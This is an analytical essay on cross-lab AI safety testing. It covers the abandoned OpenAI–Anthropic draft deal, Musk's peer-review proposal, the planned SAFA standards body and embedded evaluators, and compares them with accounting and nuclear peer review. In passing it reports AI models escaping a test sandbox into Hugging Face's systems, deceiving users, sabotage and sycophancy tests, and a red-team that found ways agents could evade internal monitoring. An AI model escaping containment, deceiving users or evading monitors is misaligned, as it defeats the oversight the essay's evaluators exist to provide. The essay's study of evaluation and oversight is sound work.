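The promise not to keep data would make it harder to copy a model through distillation, but it could make the results harder to check. Suppose OpenAI reports that Claude deceived users in 4% of runs and then deletes Claude's answers. If Anthropic replies that the grader misread half of those answers, OpenAI can no longer check. Anthropic might still have records of the conversations, because they took place on its computers. Only the company with an interest in disputing the result would then have the evidence. The companies could avoid this by giving a copy of the answers to a third party for a fixed period.

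The published accounts of the draft don't specify who could have published the results or whether either company could have reviewed the other's report before publication. These points were also unclear in 2025, and they affect a tester's independence more than the type of access does.

OpenAI and Anthropic never completed the agreement. The talks reached the formal contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to a podcast's summary of the reporting, cited in the investment column *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan suspects the lawyers decided the risks outweighed the benefits. That is plausible, but the companies could equally have run short of staff time or lost interest.

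There is no public evidence that the talks had resumed by early December 2026. The headline in 华尔街见闻 describes them as ongoing, but the article's text places them earlier in the year. The Information presented the draft as one possible answer to fears about OpenAI's technology among its employees and others, which suggests the idea could return.

If these accounts are right, the companies failed to reach a deal that would have given each of them little more access than a paying customer has. That makes them less likely to agree soon to show each other unreleased models.

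### Musk's proposals for review before release

In an interview with *The Economist* published on 23 July 2026, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, suggested that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and that they give rivals a week or two of early access to each new model. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk thinks competitors could "keep each other honest". Under his proposal, the government would act only if a company raised a security problem that nobody was working to fix. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release.

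He recorded the interview just before OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident made his proposal more urgent, but it isn't clear that the proposal would have helped. The breach happened during an internal test, so a review shortly before release might have come too late.

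A week or two is also a short time for a review. Testing in the 2025 exchange took more than a month, and the companies needed several more weeks to publish their reports. The workload would grow quickly if several developers took part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released models in the month before Musk's interview appeared. If each released a model every two months, each would have to review 18 rival models a year. At two weeks per model, that would take a single team 36 weeks.

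A company with early access to a rival's model would also learn when the rival planned to launch and what the model could do. With two weeks' notice, it could bring forward its own launch or cut its prices. Companies with weaker models would learn more from these reviews than they gave away, so the leading developer would have the least reason to join.

Musk returned to the idea in September, urging the main developers to submit their models to safety reviews and help test one another's, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic, so it would benefit if either company avoided a serious accident. It would also lose less than most competitors if the two shared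 secrets.

That month Musk also suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some people thought this unlikely because competition is so fierce. Such reviews would also conflict with the American companies' months-long joint effort to stop Chinese developers from copying their models.

The White House preferred to let the industry police itself, but one official told Curi that the leading companies first had to decide what they wanted, because "they haven't agreed on anything". Musk's plan was also voluntary and depended on cooperation. He and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were fighting in court, and he acknowledged that they would have to put aside their differences.

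### What rivals already share

AI developers exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up to promote safety research, common standards and independent evaluations. Amazon and Meta now take part too, but Musk's xAI is not a member. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, members voluntarily tell each other about vulnerabilities and threats but don't share unreleased models.

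Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect attempts at distillation. If one company catches a group of accounts copying its model, for example, it could share their pattern of requests so that the others can look for it.

In both cases the members face a common threat from outside. In a mutual evaluation, the danger comes from the partner's product, and a finding that helps the public can drive away the partner's customers. The Forum's record therefore shows that rivals can exchange sensitive information when their interests agree, but it is little evidence of what they would do with damaging findings about each other.

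### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have put more effort into agreeing on common rules than into testing each other. On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body for the most advanced AI, according to the Chinese report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026). He modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

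The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on the standards body three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

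By 24 September the body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted the government involved. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the report, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body. The order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

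According to 李, SAFA would have these tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- set the qualifications for independent auditors

The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members thought the center lacked the resources to keep up.

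The comparison with FINRA leaves out federal oversight, an important safeguard. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions, but SAFA would have no such supervisor. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that SAFA's enforcement powers were still undefined. If SAFA found that a founding company had broken the rules, it might have no way to compel a change.

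SAFA would let competitors jointly influence the testing method and decide who was qualified to use it, without letting them handle each other's models. That reduces the risk that one company designs a test to embarrass another but increases the risk that all three agree on an easy one. The tests could also be a poor fit for the products of developers outside the group.

李 reports that the group did not expect to include Meta and many developers of openly available models in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to smaller competitors. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution.

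### Trade secrets

The most obvious objection to testing by rivals is that they would learn too much. Ehsan argues that privileged access would show a competitor a model's abilities, safeguards and weaknesses, information that trade secret law normally protects. The harm to the developer would be immediate, while the safety benefits would be uncertain and spread across the public.

The draft agreement partly addressed this objection by covering only models on sale. A rival can already buy access to those and learn a lot from ordinary use, although the developers' terms of service restrict what it may do with the answers. But limiting tests to released models exposes the public to any flaw before the rival can find it.

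An intermediary could allow earlier testing. OpenAI could write a set of tests and give them to an outside evaluator working inside Anthropic, who would run them on an unreleased Claude model and send back only the scores and a few approved examples. OpenAI would learn less about Claude, and Anthropic couldn't easily train the model on tests it hadn't seen. The main drawback is that OpenAI's researchers couldn't follow up on a strange answer by changing their questions, which is how testers often find the most serious problems.

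### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Testing a rival's released model and publishing the results probably creates little legal risk, since customers can use the information to choose between products. Agreeing on when to release a model is riskier. If two companies both held back a better product for six months, their customers would go without it, even if the companies' motive was safety.

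Musk's proposal comes closer to this than the draft agreement did, because reviewers would learn about launches in advance and could press for a delay. A joint slowdown would come even closer. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Bloomberg story, describes Amodei's September essay as a call to restrain development of the most advanced systems.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said at a briefing that month that the three companies didn't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. He said competitors in many industries, including airlines, had helped each other with safety. But Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract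 data. A person familiar with the bill told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill.

As Bloomberg describes it, the exemption would cover only part of what OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025. It would clearly cover tests for help with biological weapons and probably tests for sabotage by a model, but probably not tests for invented facts about real people or sycophancy towards users with delusions. The companies may not need an exemption for those last two, but a cautious lawyer could read a list of protected subjects as a reason to avoid testing others.

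The exemption would also be limited to sharing information, and would not protect a joint decision about what to do with it. Two developers could tell each other that a model was dangerous, but they would still take a legal risk if they agreed to delay their next releases.

### Liability after a written warning

A rival's report could also become evidence in court. If a competitor warns a developer about a specific danger, the developer releases the model anyway, and that danger later harms someone, the victim's lawyers can use the report to show that the developer knew. Ehsan reports that Musk said "the liability in that case would be enormous".

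A written warning could give a developer a financial reason to fix a flaw by making it easier for victims to win damages. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing an accident with $1 billion in damage, and a fix that removes the risk costs $5 million. Suppose also that victims would have a 20% chance of winning full damages if the developer had not been warned, and an 80% chance if a written warning was on file. The warning would then raise the developer's expected liability from $2 million, which is less than the cost of the fix, to $8 million, which is more.

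With the same numbers, a developer might refuse the test. It expects to lose $2 million if it stays ignorant of the flaw but would spend $5 million on the fix if a rival found it, so refusing leaves it $3 million better off. The public would prefer the test, because the fix prevents $10 million of expected harm. Ehsan therefore thinks that voluntary testing by rivals is unstable and that a rule for every developer would remove the advantage of staying out.

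The obstacle may be smaller than this suggests. A developer's own staff also write down risks, and those records can come out in a lawsuit. Outside researchers can send warnings without the developer's agreement. A company that turned down a test to avoid learning about dangers might also look bad to a jury.

Competitors could also abuse the system. A rival that sent 50 warnings about every model would leave the developer with a record of 50 "known" risks on each, whether or not they were serious. The companies could require each warning to include steps to reproduce the problem, and ask an outside evaluator to decide which warnings counted. This would also protect an honest tester from the suspicion that it was preparing a lawsuit for someone else.

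### What embedded evaluators can see

While their draft agreement made no progress, both companies let outside evaluators see more than a rival would have seen. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to examiners who work permanently inside a bank. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

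A month later, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and two organisations that study the inner workings of models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI had also said it planned to let outside groups test models during training, which could reveal a problem months before release.

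The evaluators' funding varies. Curi reports that METR says it takes no money from the leading AI developers. Anthropic pays Faculty, and The Next Web noted in a headline that Anthropic had admitted in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way. It isn't clear which, if any, of its four evaluators OpenAI pays.

Even METR depends on the developers for access. Six people with passes to Anthropic's offices also become something like colleagues, which can make criticism harder. Bank examiners face the same problem, but they have legal powers and the bank can't make them leave.

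### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI made a similar promise within days. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of 13 October based on two people who knew about the companies' private talks with evaluators. Until at least 5 October, however, both companies sought strict control over publication in these talks because they feared that reports would expose trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved forward.

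The companies also worried that embedded staff could carry secrets to a competitor. Proposals included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-November, so the companies can't have applied such a ban to whole organisations, though they may still keep individual staff from moving between the two.

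A broader ban would have had a serious drawback, because an evaluator who has seen only one developer from the inside can't tell whether that developer's precautions are better or worse than usual. It would also have made each evaluator more dependent on a single company's goodwill.

Both companies disputed parts of the Reuters account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a say over entire reports. Its usual practice, it said, is to cut confidential details, and evaluators are free to tell readers about any large cuts.

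Reuters also saw a contract stating that the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, some developers have accepted much looser terms, and not every company needs strict control.

The terms the companies eventually announced are closer to their public promises than to their reported demands. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. But neither company clearly promised in its announcement to publish the redacted passages later, as the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would require.

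Delays can matter as much as redactions. If a developer replaces its main model every two months and an evaluator agrees to wait 60 days, the report will describe a model that most customers have stopped using. A fixed maximum delay, like Project Zero's deadline, would reduce this risk, and the evaluator wouldn't have to argue over the timing of each report.

Letting Anthropic approve new firms' reports is the weakest of these arrangements, because a new evaluator usually has the least reputation to protect and the most to gain from another contract. If Faculty works on these terms, Anthropic both pays for Faculty's report and approves the text. A favourable result from such an arrangement deserves less weight than one from METR.

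### What METR published

On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR (2026) published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was little risk that unintended goals would lead its models to cause catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well.

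This agreement is uncomfortable for Anthropic because its models are becoming more capable and METR wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

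A rival with API access could have measured how often Claude misbehaved in a staged scenario, but it could not have made that last finding because it couldn't have seen which incidents Anthropic's monitoring had missed. The review is also good evidence that Anthropic takes its promise not to veto METR's reports at least somewhat seriously.

In November, METR's next report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check its reasoning. The redactions also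 suggest that Anthropic would be unlikely to show the same material to OpenAI.

METR also took part in a test of OpenAI. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents its staff use. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. They also found that when the work began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

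### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

That outcome seems unusual, at least in public. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about advanced models. The researchers classified 211 as bad news about a specific model or developer that could matter for safety under the developers' own published frameworks, and 179 of these met their criteria for a significant risk.

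The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response to 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company documented it publicly and credited the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% figure is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a developer may fix a flaw quietly or say it was already working on the problem, as OpenAI did after the 2025 exchange. Even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 significant risks, or 43% of the total, would still have lacked a proportionate response.

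Software vendors fix nearly all the flaws that Project Zero reports, and its public lists link most of the recent fixes to a particular report and date. No AI evaluator has an equivalent list showing which findings a developer has received, what it did about them and how long it took. Flaws in models are harder to fix, but that doesn't explain why there is no list. Such a list wouldn't require a change in the law, and it would let companies prove that they had acted.

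The study is limited as evidence on who should test. It ends in August 2026, before the embedded arrangements began, and closer contact might lead to more fixes or only to more of them being made privately. It also doesn't cover tests by rival developers, so nobody knows whether companies respond more often to a competitor. They might act faster to avoid embarrassment or dismiss the findings as biased.

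### Rivals and outside evaluators compared

The table sets the terms of the draft agreement beside those that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their embedded evaluators.

| Question | A rival under the draft agreement | An embedded evaluator under the 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target? | The rival, but only from models already on sale | The evaluator and developer agree a scope, which can include internal systems |
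| Who controls access? | The developer, under a binding contract and only through an API | The developer, which can allow access close to an employee's |
| Who chooses the method? | Not reported; each company chose its own in 2025 | The evaluator, at least for those Anthropic has worked with before |
| Who decides what is published? | Not reported | Usually the evaluator, subject to redactions and possible delays; Anthropic approves reports from new firms |
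| Who pays? | The rival pays its own staff | It varies: METR says it takes no money from leading developers, while Anthropic pays Faculty |

Embedded evaluators clearly have better access than rivals do. They can check a developer's claims about its monitoring, unreleased models and internal incidents, where the danger increasingly lies. A rival may be more independent, because it doesn't need the developer's fees or future invitations to stay in business and so could refuse to join another exchange.

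Outside evaluators have personal ties to AI developers even when they take no money from them. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident, which METR examined, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to testing its models. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also notes widespread questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

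The planned standards body, SAFA, could add to these ties. 李 names Christiano and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, among its possible scientific advisers, although some people on the list had not been approached. If Barnes took the post, she would be advising a body founded by OpenAI and Anthropic on who is qualified to audit them, while running an organisation that audits both.

Evaluators can manage many of these conflicts by disclosing them and keeping the people who have them off the affected cases. That wouldn't work for a rival developer, because everyone on its testing team has the same conflict, and many probably own shares in their employer.

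## Competitors reviewing each other in accounting and nuclear power

American audit firms reviewed each other's work for about 25 years before a public regulator took over most of the job. American nuclear plant operators have done something similar since 1979. Both industries have far more experience with peer review than AI developers, who have completed one mutual evaluation.

### How audit firms reviewed each other

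Companies that sell shares to the public must hire an outside firm to audit their accounts. After several accounting scandals in the 1970s, Congress considered regulating audit firms more closely. Their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded in 1977 with a system of peer review, in which other accountants examined each member firm every three years.

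The reviewers interviewed staff and read the records of a sample of audits. They judged whether the firm had good quality controls and followed them, but they didn't redo the audits. Their public report had four possible results:

- clean
- unmodified, but with "significant" weaknesses, meaning more than a remote possibility that the firm had broken auditing standards
- modified, for serious weaknesses
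- adverse, for very serious ones

An audit firm could choose another audit firm as its reviewer, but the AICPA banned firms from reviewing each other because it feared collusion.

Reviewers rarely gave firms a bad report. Of the 1,001 reports from 1997 to 2003 that Hilary and Lennox (2005) collected for *The credibility of self-regulation*, only 34 were modified and seven were adverse. But more than half listed at least one weakness, so reviewers weren't approving firms without scrutiny.

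The largest accounting firms received favorable peer reviews, even one found to have broken independence rules. In January 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations, of varying seriousness, of the rules on independence from clients. The firm's peer review that year was unmodified, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). The following year's reviews of Ernst & Young and Arthur Andersen, two more of the "Big Five" firms, were also unmodified. McGladrey & Pullen, a smaller national firm, received a modified report from Ernst & Young. According to a Wall Street Journal account cited by CNN (2002), SEC staff had reported that final assessments of Big Five firms often ignored major mistakes.

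The Public Oversight Board, which supervised the reviews, depended on the firms for money. In May 2000 the AICPA section that ran the programme refused to pay for special investigations that the SEC had requested into the firms' independence. The board later tried to carry out more limited investigations, but by January 2002 the firms still hadn't supplied documents it had requested in July 2001. The board voted that month to disband. The AI standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would be open to the same pressure if its members controlled its budget.

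### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

Andersen audited Enron, an energy trading company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting it had overstated its earnings. That month Deloitte & Touche, one of Andersen's main competitors, finished its peer review of the firm. Deloitte found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte had also reported no problems in 1998.

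Deloitte had almost finished reviewing Andersen when Enron announced in November that it would correct several years of accounts. Deloitte then extended the review to Andersen's Houston office, which had run the Enron audit, and examined how Andersen handled the kinds of transaction involved. But it didn't examine the Enron audit itself, because the programme's rules normally excluded audits that were the subject of a lawsuit.

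A separate AICPA committee looked into alleged audit failures, but it relied mainly on public documents and what the firm told it, and only occasionally read the records of the audit in question. The audits most likely to contain serious failures therefore received less scrutiny than ordinary ones.

Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte criticized how Andersen documented some procedures and communicated with clients' audit committees. Deloitte decided that these faults didn't justify a modified report. The Public Oversight Board's staff agreed after spending about 700 hours overseeing the review.

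The case is better evidence of a badly designed review than of competitors protecting each other, though it is often cited as proof of the latter. Deloitte sampled 240 audits. If 5% of Andersen's audits had shared some fault, a random sample of that size would almost certainly have included several of them, but it could easily have missed a disastrous audit of a single client. The rules also barred Deloitte from examining the Enron audit, even after its problems were widely known, and would have barred a hostile reviewer too.

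### Whether the reviews told clients anything

Hilary and Lennox tested whether companies treated the reports as informative. They counted how many public-company clients each audit firm gained and lost in the 12 months after its review, leaving out Andersen. Client numbers rose by an average of 3.5% at firms with clean reports and fell by 6.8% at firms with modified or adverse ones. The pattern held after they controlled for firm size, pending lawsuits and the previous year's change in client numbers.

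Clients seem to have learned from the reports. The reports did not match firms' gains and losses of clients in the year before publication, and clients reacted to weaknesses that they couldn't have seen for themselves. Firms with clean reports were also less likely to have clients that the SEC had disciplined for misleading accounts. This result is less conclusive, because the SEC may have used the reports to decide whom to investigate.

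The study's most relevant finding for AI developers is that competitors gave worse reports than other reviewers did. Hilary and Lennox treated two firms as competitors if both were national or if their offices were within 50 miles of each other. When they widened the radius to 150 miles, which brought in firms that probably competed less, the estimated effect fell by about half.

Competitors may have exaggerated, but Hilary and Lennox think it more likely that other reviewers were too kind. They read every reviewed firm's reply, and none disputed the reviewer's report, which suggests the weaknesses were real. But a firm might have kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to a bad report, so this evidence isn't decisive.

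The result is encouraging for cross-developer testing, but it comes from a system without reciprocal reviews, so a harsh reviewer didn't have to worry that the firm it reviewed would review it next. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other at the same time, which makes it easier for each to go easy on the other. Most of the firms in the study were also small, with a median of 25 staff, and only seven were national. The result may not apply to two large companies that watch each other constantly.

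### Peer review compared with public inspection

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose own inspectors examine firms that audit public companies. Fees on public companies fund the PCAOB, so audit firms can't cut off its money as they did with the earlier board. Peer review continued, but from 2004 it focused on audits of private companies.

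In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) compared peer review with PCAOB inspection, using 1,982 peer reviews from 1997 to 2007 and the 545 inspection reports that the PCAOB issued through 2007. They again measured clients gained and lost over 12 months. Clients responded to peer reviews, though less strongly after 2004. Lennox and Pittman found no significant response to the PCAOB inspections.

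Lennox and Pittman attribute this to what the PCAOB published. Its reports listed faults in individual audits but gave no overall grade. By law, it also had to keep criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrected them within 12 months. When they analyzed the parts of the peer reviews separately, the overall grade and the quality-control weaknesses accounted for most of the clients' response.

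An independent inspector can therefore tell customers less than a competitor does if the rules keep the inspector's main conclusions secret. But that doesn't mean the inspectors did worse work. Lennox and Pittman cite Gunny and Zhang's finding that accounting violations in PCAOB reports were associated with lower-quality earnings figures at the firms' clients. Peer reviews showed no such association. In favor of peer review, Lennox and Pittman cite a study by Casterella and colleagues, which used an insurer's records and found that bad peer reviews were associated with overworked staff and risky clients.

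Peer review also let audit firms change reviewers, a weakness that public inspection avoided because firms could not replace their PCAOB inspectors. Among firms that had received a modified or adverse report, 18 of 26 (69%) had a different reviewer the next time, compared with 32% of other firms. The pattern fits the suspicion that firms sought more lenient reviewers, though some reviewers may have chosen to stop reviewing difficult firms.

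Public inspection hasn't solved the problem of bad audits. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated that the PCAOB had fined the four largest firms only $6.5 million when it could have sought about $1.6 billion, Quartz reported. In July 2023, the board found the state of the industry "completely unacceptable", according to *22 years after the $63 billion Enron collapse, a key audit review* (Shin, 2023).

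### How nuclear operators review each other

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards across the industry. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

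INPO regularly sends each plant a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other operators. The team watches the plant's employees at work and checks records. INPO then grades the plant and discusses the findings with the company's senior managers. It keeps the grades from the public, but Rees describes meetings at which chief executives saw how their plants compared with everyone else's. An executive whose plant had a poor grade had to face the peers whose businesses that plant was endangering.

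Poor grades can also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. Federal law gives operators another reason to care about each other's safety by requiring all of them to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers. For example, if a $5 billion claim were split equally among 100 reactors, the owners would owe $50 million per reactor.

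The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine an operator or shut down its plant, and Rees argues that INPO's influence depended partly on this threat. For example, INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

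Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation fell considerably in the years after INPO was founded. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and every operator joined INPO, which left no comparison group. Peer review also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

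INPO's secrecy encourages operators to be candid but makes its work hard for outsiders to check. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO safety reports that a public-interest group had requested. The public can still read the NRC's own inspection reports, so it doesn't have to rely on INPO alone.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

| Condition | Large audit firms before 2002 | Nuclear operators | AI developers |
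|---|---|---|---|
| One company's disaster hurts the others | Partly: Enron led to regulation of them all, but rivals gained Andersen's clients | Strongly, through public opinion, insurance and liability | Partly: it could bring regulation, but rivals could gain customers |
| They compete directly | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Reviewers see internal records | Yes, except for audits in litigation | Yes | Not in the 2025 exchange |
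| The reviewed company can review its reviewer | No | Not one to one, because teams are mixed | Yes, in a mutual evaluation |
| A regulator can step in | Yes, but it left routine reviews to the profession | Yes, with inspectors at every plant | Powers vary by country, and no regulator has a comparable presence |

AI developers resemble audit firms more than nuclear operators. The most important difference from nuclear power is probably that AI developers compete with each other. For most of INPO's early history, nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so one could show another how it ran a reactor without losing customers. An AI developer that showed a competitor its methods could give away its main commercial advantage.

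From the late 1990s, many American reactors passed to companies that sell electricity in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety had not deteriorated at these plants and had improved on some measures, which suggests that competition need not ruin nuclear safety. This is only weakly reassuring for AI, because electricity is the same whoever generates it, and a generator gains little by learning how a rival trains its operators.

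The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies create a safety institute modelled on INPO. It recognised that oil companies competed more directly than nuclear plant operators and had more technology to protect. It also called for stronger government regulation, which the institute would supplement rather than replace.

AI developers could create some of the missing conditions by agreement. They could ban reciprocal reviews, as the accountants did, and have OpenAI test Anthropic, Anthropic test Google and Google test OpenAI. A company could then no longer answer a harsh report with a harsh review of its tester, though it could still retaliate in other ways. The developers could also set up a shared fund to compensate victims of a serious accident, which would give each company a direct financial interest in the others' safety. But they couldn't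 create a regulator like the NRC, and INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests that without one, a company can ignore its peers for years.
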